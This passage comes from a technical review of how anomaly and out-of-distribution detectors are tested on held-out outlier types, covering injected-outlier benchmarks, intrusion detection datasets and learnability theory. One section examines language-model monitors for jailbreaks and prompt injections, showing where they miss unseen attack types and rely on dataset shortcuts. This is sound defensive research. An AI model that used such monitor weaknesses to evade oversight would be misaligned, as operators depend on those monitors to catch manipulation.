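The bank study has a similar problem, although its basic detection methods train only on clean data. Peysakhovich and Sieradzki combined several methods into an ensemble. They chose the methods, their weights and the voting rule by F1 on the injected errors, then reported F1 on the same errors. The ensemble had an F1 of 0.61 to 0.75 on four datasets, compared with 0.51 to 0.66 for the best single method on each. Some of that lead probably comes from tuning on the test errors. They also set the size of most of the errors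 by trial to make them detectable, so how high the scores are depends partly on the sizes they chose.

All six statistical methods in the study missed every frozen value, an error that occurs when a data feed gets stuck and the system repeats the previous day's figure. They missed these errors because a repeated value is ordinary in itself. Adding a rule that flags any value identical to the previous day's raised recall from 0% to 100%. This is a good reason to install such a rule, but the 100% was guaranteed because the rule checks for exactly the pattern used to inject the errors. If frozen values had been a held-out type, nobody would have written the rule, and recall would presumably have stayed at 0%. In a real feed, only one of several inputs might freeze. The output would then still change slightly each day, and the rule would miss the error.

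The overlap can be larger and less visible for detectors pretrained on artificial datasets, which need only a table of supposedly normal examples to score new inputs. Zhou and Akoglu (2026), in *When Less Compute Is More*, compared three of them, whose pretraining outliers come from different generators:

- OutFormer learned from three families of generated data: mixtures of bell curves, networks of causal links, and copulas, which model how variables depend on one another.
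- TACTIC learned from rare classes in causal networks, along with outliers made by shifting or widening bell curves.
- ICLAD learned from rare classes in causal networks and from outliers made by adding noise to some of the variables.

They tested all three on SynBench, the synthetic part of the MacrOData benchmark, and on three benchmarks of real data. SynBench's 800 datasets come from the same generators as OutFormer's training data. The table gives mean ROC-AUC.

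| Detector | SynBench (synthetic) | OddBench | OvRBench | ADBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OutFormer | 0.975 | 0.740 | 0.709 | 0.853 |
| ICLAD | 0.923 | 0.769 | 0.745 | 0.891 |
| TACTIC | 0.827 | 0.736 | 0.715 | 0.832 |

OutFormer led on SynBench but was behind ICLAD on every real benchmark. Its lead over TACTIC shrank from 0.148 on SynBench to 0.004 on OddBench, and TACTIC was slightly ahead on OvRBench. All three detectors were tested on the same data within each benchmark, so differences in difficulty between benchmarks can't alone explain why the order changed. The most likely explanation is that OutFormer had been trained on SynBench's outlier types, while at least some of them were new to ICLAD and TACTIC. OutFormer had also learned what SynBench's normal data look like, which may account for some of its lead.

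Zhou and Akoglu found another sign of this match inside the model. OutFormer passes data through ten layers, and they checked which layer's output gave the best result on each dataset. On SynBench, the best layer was usually the last, which is the one the model was trained to predict from, and picking the best layer for each dataset raised mean ROC-AUC by only 0.002. On the real benchmarks, the best layer varied widely, and picking it raised ROC-AUC by 0.034 to 0.062.

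This affects how to read OutFormer's first place in MacrOData overall, since SynBench makes up about a third of MacrOData's datasets. However, the shared generator didn't help equally with every outlier type. OutFormer ranked only in the middle on outliers with broken or reversed causal links.

SynBench also gives detectors normal data that contains no outliers, which few users have. When Zhou and Akoglu put outliers among OutFormer's supposedly normal examples, at about their natural rate, its ROC-AUC on OddBench fell from 0.740 to 0.580.

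### What injection does well

With injected outliers, an evaluator knows the type of each one and can vary one thing at a time. Liu and colleagues used this to explain a weakness of GCNAE, which differs from DOMINANT only in that it doesn't reconstruct the graph's links. On structural outliers in Cora, GCNAE had a ROC-AUC of 0.525 and DOMINANT 0.930, so reconstructing the links must be responsible for the difference. This would have been less clear with real outliers of mixed and unknown type. The comparison holds despite the clique leak, although the leak leaves open whether DOMINANT detects unrelated neighbours or just many links.

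Evaluators can also make injected outliers more realistic by fitting a statistical model to real normal data and then altering the model to generate outliers of a chosen type. Steinbuss and Böhm did this in a 2021 benchmark of 19 datasets, and Liu and colleagues recommend the same approach for graphs.

An evaluator who has specified both distributions can calculate the highest ROC-AUC any detector could reach. Suppose normal values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and outliers follow one with the same centre and a standard deviation of 3. The best possible detector scores each value by its distance from the centre, and its ROC-AUC is (2/π) × arctan 3, or about 0.80. A detector that reaches 0.79 therefore has almost no room to improve, but with real outliers nobody knows the limit.

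Some procedures avoid one-feature traces by design. For one of SynBench's types, Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues express each value as a percentile and reverse some of the percentiles, so that the 90th becomes the 10th. Normal percentiles are evenly spread and remain so after the reversal. Each variable on its own therefore looks the same as before, and only its relation to the others changes. (If a variable has no relation to the others, reversing it produces an ordinary input with the label "outlier".)

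Benchmarks built from real classes avoid generators. For OvRBench, Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues took classification tables, treated the largest class as normal and used a sample of the other classes as outliers. For OddBench, they searched millions of public tables for categories such as "fraud" or "failure", then inspected 2,907 candidates by hand and kept 790. These outliers have no traces of an injection procedure, and their classes can serve as outlier types. But the evaluator can't set their difficulty, and a minority class isn't necessarily abnormal in any useful sense. Both benchmarks also favour easier outliers, because they include only tables in which a classifier trained with labels can tell the outliers from the normal data reasonably well.

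### Checking a test with injected outliers

The simplest check is to score the test set with single features, such as vector length, number of links, the largest jump or the size of an image file. It is best to choose these in advance, because with over a thousand features, one will separate a small set of outliers by chance. If a single feature does nearly as well as the detector, the test provides little evidence that the detector has learned anything more. This doesn't prove that the outliers are unrealistic, since DegNorm also had a ROC-AUC of 0.893 on the real outliers in Weibo. Whether or not the outliers are realistic, Huang and colleagues advise reporting how much the detector improves on a baseline that uses only the leaked information when a leak is hard to avoid.

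A related control is to put normal inputs through the same procedure without making them abnormal. For the nuts, the evaluator could copy a patch of clean metal from one good nut and paste it onto the same place on another. If the detector flags these images more often than unedited ones, it is reacting to the editing.

Using several generators shows how much a result depends on any one of them. AnomalyDAE fell from first to last on PubMed because the researchers changed how they made structural outliers, though they still called them by the same name. Papers should therefore report results separately for each generator as well as each outlier type.

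To test a detector on unknown outlier types, an evaluator has to keep at least one generator out of everything the builders do, including pretraining, tuning and writing rules. Withholding only some of a generator's settings isn't enough, because cliques of 10 and cliques of 15 leave the same kind of trace. The bank could have tuned its ensemble on seven kinds of error and tested it on the eighth, then repeated this with each kind held out in turn. For OutFormer, one could leave copulas out of pretraining and test on outliers made with them. Running this test with both familiar and unfamiliar normal data would show how much of OutFormer's advantage comes from having trained on that type of outlier.

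None of this replaces a comparison with real outliers, even if only a few dozen are available. Results on synthetic and real outliers can disagree. Zhou and Akoglu trained a small additional network, using only synthetic data, to choose which of OutFormer's layers to use for each dataset. The network lowered ROC-AUC from 0.975 to 0.967 on SynBench, so a researcher with only that benchmark might have discarded it. But it raised ROC-AUC from 0.740 to 0.761 on OddBench and also helped on the other two real benchmarks.

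## Tests on held-out attack types in network security and language-model monitoring

Attackers can switch methods when a detector starts to catch one, so a security detector is likely to encounter attack types its builders have never seen. Intrusion detection researchers were running large tests on held-out attack types by 1998, and people who build monitors for language models now run similar ones.

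### The DARPA evaluations

The first large test was an evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency, which Lippmann, Fried and colleagues describe in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*. They built a network that imitated the traffic between a small Air Force base and the internet. Six research groups tuned their systems on seven weeks of this traffic, with the attacks labelled, and then ran them on two weeks of unlabelled traffic that included attack types absent from the training data.

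The attacks fell into four categories: denial of service, probes that scan a network for information, remote-to-local attacks that let an outsider into a machine, and user-to-root attacks that give an ordinary user full control. Lippmann and colleagues compared how well the two best systems in each category detected old and new attacks, at 10 false alarms a day. These systems caught 63% to 93% of the old attacks, depending on the category. They caught fewer than 25% of the new denial-of-service and remote-to-local attacks, but did about as well on new probes and user-to-root attacks as on old ones.

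Lippmann and colleagues explain the difference by noting that the new probes used the same network services as the old ones and that the new user-to-root attacks left traces similar to those of the old ones. However, the test contained only 17 probes and 38 user-to-root attacks, old and new together, so a moderate drop in detection in either category could have gone unnoticed.

Ten false alarms a day is a strict limit, equal to a false positive rate of about 0.015%, because the network carried about 66,000 normal sessions a day. The 1% rate used in many later studies would have produced 660 false alarms a day, and Lippmann and colleagues considered a system with hundreds a day almost unusable.

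*Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) reports on the second evaluation, which concentrated on new attacks and tested 18 systems on more than 200 attacks of 58 types. At 10 false alarms a day, the best system in each category caught on average 72% of old attacks, excluding those disguised to avoid detection, but only 19% of new ones. No system detected any attack from ten of the types.

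Even 19% probably overstates how well a typical system detected unknown types. The figure is for the best system in each category, chosen by its results on the test data, and the evaluators counted only attacks that a system was designed to detect. They also used "new" to mean new since 1998. Some of the new attacks were therefore known types, because the training data included several of them, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset*.

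Some systems also missed attacks because they didn't monitor the protocol that an attack used, or looked only at packet headers when the evidence was in the contents. No training examples could have helped these systems without a change to their inputs. Lippmann and colleagues suggest predicting such misses by comparing the traces an attack leaves with the data a system reads.

### KDD Cup 1999 and its faults

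The KDD Cup 1999 machine-learning contest used the 1998 traffic, converted into a table with one row per connection. The official task description, UCI KDD Archive's *Intrusion Detector Learning*, lists 24 attack types in the training data and 14 that appear only in the test data, but *Learning intrusion detection* (Laskov, Düssel and colleagues, 2005) lists 22 known types and 17 unknown ones.

The contest results show that a detector can have a high overall detection rate and still miss most attacks in one category. The winning entry flagged 92% of all attack records at a false positive rate of about 0.5%, based on figures in Elkan (1999), *Results of the KDD'99 Classifier Learning Contest*. But denial-of-service attacks, which the entry detected well, also made up 92% of all attack records. The entry classified 90% of the remote-to-local records as normal. Elkan's figures combine old and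 new attack types within each category, so they can't show how much of this failure was due to new types.

Laskov and colleagues separated known attack types from unknown ones. They drew smaller samples in which 5% of connections were attacks and no attack type dominated. Seven detectors trained with labels did well on known types, and the best caught 95% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. All seven did much worse on unknown types. Four detectors that used no labels did about equally well on known and unknown types, roughly matching the other seven's results on unknown types.

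The detectors that don't use labels serve as a control here, as KDAD did on the metal nuts. If the unknown attacks had been harder to find, these detectors should have done worse on them too. They did not, so the drop among the other seven probably came from the lack of training examples of those attacks.

Problems with the KDD Cup 99 data limit what we can conclude from tests on held-out attack types. Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues found in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* that 78% of the training records and 75% of the test records were duplicates. They also trained seven standard methods three times each, and all 21 models agreed on the correct label for about 87% of the test records, which makes it hard to tell good detectors from mediocre ones. Many researchers had also drawn their test data from the official training set, which contains none of the 14 attack types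 found only in the official test set.

Some attacks in the original DARPA traffic also contained artifacts of the simulation. According to Tavallaee and colleagues, Mahoney and Chan found that one packet field took the values 126 and 253 only in hostile traffic, while most normal traffic had 127 or 254. A detector could flag a new attack from this field alone, much as it could find injected outliers from traces left by the editing. The KDD table does not include this field.

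The table also leaves out useful information. In *Detecting Known and Novel Network Intrusions*, Bouzida and Cuppens found that most remote-to-local attacks in the test data had rows identical to those of many normal connections. A detector can't tell these apart, even if it has trained on the attack.

Tavallaee and colleagues removed the duplicates and many of the easy records to make NSL-KDD, the collection that Lau and colleagues used. FKIE-CAD, a German cybersecurity research group, advises using NSL-KDD "with reservations, if at all".

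### Leaving out one attack family at a time

More recent studies use newer traffic and hold out each attack type in turn. The most detailed is by Zaro, whose average results appeared earlier. Zaro used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, which covers five days of traffic. Removing duplicates and contradictory labels left about 1.7 million records. The isolation forest was trained only on normal traffic, while the other detectors were also trained on five of the six attack families. Each detector was then tested on the held-out family. The table shows recall at a false positive rate of 1%, averaged over five runs.

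| Held-out family | Attacks in each test | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 5,000 | 99% | 98% | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| Distributed denial of service | 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Port scans | 2,309 | 48% | 10% | 6% | 7% | 61% |
| Password guessing | 2,080 | 57% | 4% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Botnets | 221 | 94% | 21% | 29% | 18% | 2% |
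| Web attacks | 32 | 59% | 9% | 16% | 6% | 0% |

Random forest and XGBoost combine many decision trees, while 1D-CNN and FT-Transformer are neural networks. All four caught nearly every attack when trained on all the attack families, so the features distinguish these attacks from normal traffic, whereas the KDD Cup features don't for many remote-to-local attacks. The misses in the table therefore come from leaving a family out of training.

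Recall on known families would probably be lower in real use, because here records from the same attack session could appear in both the training and test data. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) avoids this by holding out a whole attack campaign at a time. This tests whether a detector can recognise a new instance of a known attack type. That is harder than recognising another record from the same session, but easier than detecting an unknown type.

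Both neural networks caught every distributed denial-of-service attack after training on ordinary denial-of-service attacks, but they missed 96% of the ordinary attacks after training on distributed ones. Zaro attributes the success to the resemblance between the two families, but resemblance can't explain why the networks failed in the other direction. Perhaps the ordinary attacks are more varied, so that they cover the distributed attacks but aren't covered by them. Training on one type and testing on another in both directions, as Dong and colleagues did with UNSW-NB15, can reveal such asymmetries.

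Detectors trained only on normal traffic missed most attacks at this false positive rate. Averaged over the six families, the isolation forest caught 10.5% of attacks and an autoencoder caught 4.6%. But the isolation forest outperformed all four label-using detectors on port scans, so labels for other attacks did not always give a detector an advantage.

The detectors would have looked far better if judged by ROC-AUC instead of recall. The isolation forest had a ROC-AUC of 0.88 on distributed denial-of-service attacks but a recall of 0%, and XGBoost had a ROC-AUC of 0.95 on port scans but a recall of 10%.

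Results also varied widely between runs. The random forest caught 81% to 85% of port scans in two runs and 23% to 26% in the other three. Each test included 2,309 port scans, too many for chance in the test sample to explain the gap. The choice of training records must have affected whether the detector found this new attack type, so someone who trained it once could have concluded either that it catches most port scans or that it misses most of them.

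An attack family's name is a poor guide to how well detectors will recognize it in another collection. Zaro repeated the experiment with three of the detectors on a second collection, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. XGBoost's recall on held-out password guessing was 4% on the first collection and 100% on the second. Its mean recall over the six families rose from 40% to 71%, while 1D-CNN's stayed below 30%.

Zaro had planned to imitate unknown attacks by altering known ones, and added the held-out families only to check the imitation. The check showed that the altered attacks were a poor substitute for unknown ones. With moderate alterations, they stayed close to the attacks they came from, and the detectors still caught 90.9% to 99.7% of them. They also could not be used to choose between the two best detectors, because the random forest and XGBoost both caught 99.7% of the altered attacks, although the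 random forest caught nearly twice as many attacks from the held-out families.

Other studies report similar drops but control the false positive rate less carefully. *Robust Anomaly Detection in Network Traffic* (2025), which also uses CIC-IDS2017, reports that two neural networks were nearly perfect on familiar attacks but lost much of their recall on new ones. LOF had high recall on new attacks but raised more false alarms, which could explain why this result looks better for normal-only detectors than Zaro's.

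In *Jev-IDS* (2026), a random forest trained on very few labelled examples caught every attack of a novel type, but only 59.8% of the inputs it flagged in the whole test were attacks. A detector that flagged everything would have the same recall. The study also tested a detector called JEV, whose recall on novel attacks rose from 0.62 to between 0.72 and 0.75 when it was given labelled examples of other attack types. On novel remote-to-local attacks, JEV's recall never exceeded 0.26, and the recall of a detector based on Google's Gemini model never exceeded 0.07 with labelled examples.

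*A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports the false positive rate at which a detector reaches 95% recall on each attack class, rather than the usual recall at a fixed false positive rate. This is informative when every detector's recall at a 1% false positive rate is close to zero, since it shows how many false alarms a detector would raise to catch 95% of the attacks in a class.

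### Splitting by date

An evaluator can also train a detector on earlier traffic and test it on later traffic, as in the AnoShift benchmark, instead of choosing which attack types to hold out. This is closer to how detectors are used in practice, but normal traffic also changes over time. A lower score may mean that the detector misses new types of attack, that known attacks have changed, or that the detector flags later normal traffic as abnormal.

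Zaro separated some of these effects by training on the earliest 70% of the records in each family and of normal traffic, then testing on the rest. Every family tested had also appeared in training, so only drift within the families and in normal traffic could affect the results. Recall fell slightly for the two tree-based detectors, to 99.5% and 99.8%, and fell to 96.2% for 1D-CNN. All three raised more false alarms than intended.

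Zaro then left out each family as well. Compared with the random split, the split by date lowered mean recall on held-out families from 76% to 70% for the random forest, from 40% to 37% for XGBoost and from 26% to 18% for 1D-CNN. These losses slightly understate the effect of drift, because the threshold that produced the extra false alarms was too lenient for the later traffic. Even so, leaving out a family lowered recall far more than splitting by date did. The data cover only five days of traffic, so they can't show the effect of several years of drift.

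A split by date is most useful when the evaluator reports the false positive rate on later normal traffic, recall on later attacks of known types, and recall on attack types that first appear after the split.

### Monitors for language models

Companies use monitors to flag harmful or manipulated input to language models. Some prompts ask directly for harmful content. Jailbreaks are designed to get around a model's safety training, and prompt injections are designed to replace the user's instructions with an attacker's, often through an email or web page that the model reads. Most monitors are trained on labelled examples of these attacks, so they have the same problem with unknown types as other detectors trained on labels.

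*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested monitors that use a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt, instead of the prompt itself. Fomin ran about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets through several language models. The monitor scores each prompt by multiplying each activation at the end of the user's message by a learned weight, adding up the results and rescaling the sum.

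Fomin evaluated the monitors in two ways. In ordinary cross-validation, the monitor trains on four-fifths of the prompts and scores the rest, so every dataset appears in both parts. In the held-out test, it trains on all the datasets but one and scores the one left out. (Two very similar datasets counted as one, which made 17 rounds.)

| Language model | ROC-AUC, ordinary test | ROC-AUC, held-out datasets |
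|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

All four monitors scored nearly perfectly on the ordinary test, which hid the differences between them. The Llama monitor wrongly scored an attack below a harmless prompt in 0.4% of pairs on the ordinary test and in 8.8% on held-out datasets.

Part of the drop may come from how Fomin calculated the second column. A separate monitor scored each held-out dataset, and the ROC-AUC pools the scores from all the monitors. If one monitor tends to give higher scores than another, the pooled ranking gets worse even if each monitor ranks its own prompts well. Some pooling is unavoidable because 11 of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so they have no ROC-AUC of their own.

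Results for single datasets avoid this problem and still show drops, some of them large. On the six datasets with official test sets, the Llama monitor's accuracy was 1 to 25 percentage points lower when the dataset was held out of training. With a fixed threshold, its recall on held-out datasets made up entirely of attacks ranged from 43% to 99%. The 99% was on InjecAgent, where the attacks reach the model through its tools. The monitor for the smallest Qwen model caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

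This test also holds out normal data, which Zaro's does not. The Llama monitor wrongly flagged 0.4% of prompts in one held-out harmless dataset and 17.4% in another, a collection of office emails. A pooled score therefore combines missed attacks with false alarms on unfamiliar normal input, as it does with a split by date.

### Learning the dataset instead of the attack

A monitor can do well in an ordinary test by recognising where a prompt came from. Suppose that, in both the training and test data, all the harmless examples are office emails and all the attacks are chat messages. A monitor that treats anything laid out like an email as harmless, and everything else as an attack, will score perfectly. In use, it would miss an attack that arrived by email.

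For 11 of the 17 datasets in Fomin's collection, knowing which dataset a prompt came from is enough to know its label. A simple classifier identified the source dataset from the Llama model's activations 89% of the time, compared with about 14% for always guessing the largest dataset. A monitor could therefore use the source to predict the label, though these results don't establish that it does.

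To look for features that depend on particular datasets, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full monitor with its weight when a dataset was left out. If w is the full weight and w₍₋ᵢ₎ the weight without dataset i, the feature's retention is

r = the smallest value of w₍₋ᵢ₎ / w over all datasets i

Fomin calculated retention for features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into parts that are easier to interpret. A feature whose weight falls from 2 to 0.1 when one dataset is missing has a retention of at most 0.05. Of the 50 features with the largest weights in the Llama monitor, 14 had a retention below 0.5, and Fomin calls these shortcuts. A cut-off of 0.3 would give 7 shortcuts, and a cut-off of 0.7 would give 28.

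Removing the 14 shortcuts changed ROC-AUC by only 0.1 percentage points, so Fomin does not claim that they cause the drop. Other features may carry the same information. In a separate experiment, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the datasets. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one held-out dataset of email attacks, fell by 34 points on InjecAgent, and fell slightly overall. Information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with information that identifies an attack, so it is hard to remove the first without losing some of the second.

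The simplest shortcut, inferring the label from a prompt's source, can't fully explain the drop in accuracy. Five of the datasets contain both attacks and harmless prompts, so the source doesn't give away the label, yet holding out one of these datasets still lowered accuracy by 12.5 points on average. The held-out datasets may contain unfamiliar attacks, or their makers may have drawn the line between harmful and harmless differently.

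A held-out dataset may contain the same types of attack as the training datasets, so Fomin also held out whole categories of prompt. The table gives the Llama monitor's accuracy.

| Category | One dataset held out | Whole category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Injections through outside material | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

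The two datasets of harmful requests are very similar, so training on one helped the monitor with the other. Training on related injection datasets hardly helped, and accuracy on one injection dataset rose by 10 points when the other two were also left out of training. The jailbreak figure is harder to interpret because some of the mixed datasets also contain jailbreaks. If those datasets stayed in the training data, the monitor was still trained on some jailbreaks.

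Fomin notes that the evaluation of TaskTracker, an earlier monitor, held out attack types but took the training and test prompts from the same datasets. The monitor could therefore have recognised an unknown type by its source. A stricter test would hold out both the attack type and the dataset, and include harmless prompts from the new dataset to penalise a monitor that flags everything unfamiliar.

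A monitor can flag the prompts in an attack family for reasons unrelated to the attack. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which tests monitors of internal activity on twelve jailbreak families, found that the prompts in one family all shared the same underlying request, so a monitor might have flagged the request and ignored the attack. The researchers rebuilt the family with 850 different requests and also tested those requests without the text that the attack adds. A monitor that gives both versions the same score is responding to the request.

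Harmless prompts need a similar control. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) includes a dataset of harmless prompts that contain words typical of prompt injections, which exposes monitors that react to the words alone. False alarms can make a detector impractical despite very high recall. In Fomin's tests, a published detector from the company Deepset caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

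## What held-out tests can show about reliability

Suppose the nut factory's detector was trained only on good nuts and scratched ones, yet it catches nearly all the bent, flipped and discoloured nuts in a held-out-type test. To conclude that it will also catch a defect nobody has thought of yet, the engineers have to assume that the new defect will resemble the held-out ones in whatever way made those easy to find, and the test can't confirm this assumption.

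### Counting types instead of examples

The assumption is easiest to examine in its most favourable form, where the evaluator draws k outlier types for the test, independently and at random, from a pool of all the types that could ever occur. The next new type will come from the same pool. Before testing, the evaluator also decides what counts as missing a type, such as a recall below 80% at a false positive rate of 1%.

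If the detector misses a share p of the types in the pool, the probability that it misses none in the test is (1 − p)^k. Suppose it does miss none. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^k = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Types tested, none missed | 95% upper bound on the share of types missed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
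| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

With three held-out defect types, the factory can't rule out that its detector misses more than half of all types. The formula doesn't include the number of examples per type. Photographing 10,000 bent nuts instead of 25 would give a more precise estimate of recall for bending but no information about other defects.

When six attack families were held out in turn, Zaro's random forest caught at least 90% of the attacks in three of them. If those families were random draws, a 95% confidence interval for the share of families on which recall falls below 90% would run from 12% to 88%. The interval is this wide, despite more than 14,600 attacks in the tests, because there were only six families.

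The formula strictly applies to a single detector tested on outlier types it has never seen. A detector trained only on normal data meets this condition. When a detector also learns from labeled outliers and the evaluator rotates the held-out type, each round trains a different detector on mostly the same data. The results then describe the method of building detectors, and the bound is only approximate for the deployed detector.

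### Why real test types are not random draws

Evaluators test on the types that people have noticed and collected, and people notice obvious defects first. Suppose half of all defect types are obvious and half are subtle, and a detector catches every obvious type and misses every subtle one. If it is tested on ten types drawn at random, the chance that it catches all ten is 0.1%. But if inspectors are nine times as likely to collect an obvious type as a subtle one, 90% of the collected types will be obvious, and that chance rises to 35%. Evaluators who saw the detector catch all ten would report that it misses at most 26% of types, when it misses 50%.

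Named types may also be variants of one another, like the two forms of Barrett's oesophagus in Hyper-Kvasir. If ten defects come from three underlying faults, the test is closer to one with three types than ten, so the bound is closer to 63% than 26%.

The assumption fails completely for attacks, because attackers choose their methods after the detector is in place. Suppose a detector misses only 1% of possible attack types. Someone who tries types at random needs about 100 attempts on average to find one that gets through, and can then use it every time. The detector may then miss nearly all attacks, even though it still misses only 1% of types. The results for monitors on held-out jailbreaks and prompt injections therefore describe attacks that already exist, and no bound of this kind extends them to attacks that people design against the monitor.

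### What a detector can learn from normal data alone

Instead of sampling types, learning theorists ask whether one method could work for every type in some large collection. The standard definition comes from Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They call a pair of distributions, one for normal data and one for OOD inputs, a domain. Let H be the set of detectors that an algorithm can choose from. The risk R_D(h) of a detector h in domain D is its average loss, which counts both false alarms and misses. (With several normal classes, it also counts normal inputs that end up in the wrong class.)

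OOD detection is learnable if there is an algorithm A and an error limit ε(n), which shrinks to zero as n grows, such that in every domain D of the collection

average of R_D(A(S)) − lowest R_D(h) for any h in H ≤ ε(n)

Here S is a sample of n normal inputs, and the average is over possible samples. The algorithm never sees an OOD input, and the same algorithm and the same ε(n) must work for every domain in the collection. If the collection includes outliers nobody has imagined, the guarantee covers them too.

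Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can meet this standard for the collection of all domains, provided H contains at least two detectors that flag different inputs. The proof starts from something normal data can't reveal, the share α of future inputs that will be outliers. Because the algorithm doesn't know α, it has to choose a detector that is close to the best for every α. When α is near 0, almost only false alarms matter, and when α is near 1, almost only misses do. One detector must therefore come close to the lowest possible risk on both counts, which requires that

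lowest total risk = (1 − α) × lowest false-alarm risk + α × lowest miss risk

This equation fails when normal inputs and outliers overlap. Suppose the weights of good nuts follow a bell curve centred on 0 and those of faulty nuts one centred on 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The right-hand side is 0 because flagging nothing avoids all false alarms and flagging everything avoids all misses, but no detector can avoid both. If half the nuts are faulty, the best threshold is 0.5, and it misclassifies 31% of nuts. If a tenth are faulty, the best threshold is about 2.7. A sample of good nuts doesn't show which threshold to use.

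Fang and colleagues prove a similar theorem for ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on the share of outliers. Here the obstacle is the outlier type. Suppose one fault makes nuts heavier by 1 standard deviation on average and another makes them lighter by the same amount. Ranking nuts by weight gives a ROC-AUC of 0.76 for the heavy ones, the highest possible, but 0.24 for the light ones. Ranking them by distance from the average weight gives 0.64 for both. A builder who doesn't know which fault will occur has to give up some performance on each, but one who has seen only the heavy fault may be tempted to rank by weight.

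Fang and colleagues show that OOD detection can be unlearnable even when normal and OOD inputs never overlap and H has a finite VC dimension. VC dimension measures how flexibly the members of H can divide up inputs. In ordinary classification, where the training data include every class, a finite VC dimension is enough for learning.

Fang and colleagues also find cases in which learning is possible. In one, there are finitely many possible inputs, normal and OOD inputs never overlap, and H contains almost every conceivable detector. A large enough sample will then include nearly all the normal inputs that are at all common, and the detector can flag everything else. This is of little practical help, since there are 2^10,000 possible black-and-white images of just 100 × 100 pixels. In another case, there are finitely many possible normal distributions. Learning is then possible exactly when,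 for each of them, a single detector comes close to both the lowest false-alarm risk and the lowest miss risk for every OOD distribution that might accompany it. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

### Assumptions that make detection possible

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extends these results with a weaker notion of learning. The definition above describes uniform learning, where the builder can state in advance how many normal examples are enough for every domain. In non-uniform learning, the algorithm still reaches the required accuracy, but the number of examples it needs can depend on the domain and has no fixed limit.

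Even non-uniform learning can be impossible when normal and OOD inputs never overlap. Suppose the weights of good nuts fill a range evenly, except for one exact weight that only faulty nuts have. If that weight could be anywhere in the range, a detector that accepts a share a of the range flags 1 − a of the good nuts and misses the fault with probability a. These two rates add up to 1, as they would if the detector flagged nuts at random. Weighing more good nuts doesn't help, because you can't tell from any finite sample which weight is missing. Garov and Chaudhuri use the same kind of gap to disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension would be enough once some detector in H makes no errors.

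They also prove a version of the "no free lunch" theorem, the classic result that no learning method works for every problem. It applies to collections of domains in which arbitrarily large sets of inputs can be divided into normal and OOD in every possible way, and in which the inputs in each group can occur with any frequency. For such a collection, no fixed number of normal examples is enough, because for any sample size, some domain has many more normal inputs than the sample could cover, and the sample gives no way to tell the uncovered ones from outliers.

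Stronger assumptions turn several of the negative results into positive ones:

| What the builder assumes | Can an algorithm learn? | Is there a sample size that always suffices? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal and OOD inputs never overlap | No | No |
| They are more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | Only if normal data fit in a region of known size |
| They never overlap, and the density of one of them is smooth to a known degree | Yes | Only if normal data fit in a region of known size |
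| They never overlap, and the normal region is convex (has no dents or holes) | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| As above, and normal data have a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

When the distance τ is known, the algorithm accepts every input within τ of a training example. This is the nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 and a threshold of τ. It never accepts an outlier, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows.

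Knowing the shape of the normal region also helps. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, study this problem as learning from positive examples only. The basic method accepts an input only if every possible region that fits the sample contains it. Suppose the factory knows that good nuts fill some rectangle of widths and weights. The method then draws the smallest rectangle around the good nuts it has seen. No outlier from outside the true rectangle can pass. With a sample of about 350 good nuts, the factory can also be 95% confident that the method wrongly flags at most 5% of good nuts.

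Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, consider algorithms that must output a region from the original family and may not make random choices. They describe a family for which the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle whether such an algorithm exists. The result has no direct bearing on practice, because it requires an uncountable set of possible inputs.

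The guarantees for the rectangle and the distance τ cover types that nobody has imagined, which no held-out-type test can do. But each guarantee depends on an assumption about where outliers lie. If the factory makes small and large nuts, a faulty nut as wide as a large one and as light as a small one falls inside the rectangle around the good nuts. A held-out-type test can disprove the assumption by including such a type. If every tested type lies outside the rectangle, the assumption has passed the test, but a later type could still violate it.

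The impossibility theorems concern the worst domain in a large collection, so they don't rule out a detector that works well on the faults one factory's machines produce. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors succeed in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, such as a gap between normal and OOD inputs. That is plausible, but the gap may be wider in benchmarks than in use, since people tend to collect the outlier types that are easiest to tell apart from normal data.

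### Whether common detectors measure the right thing

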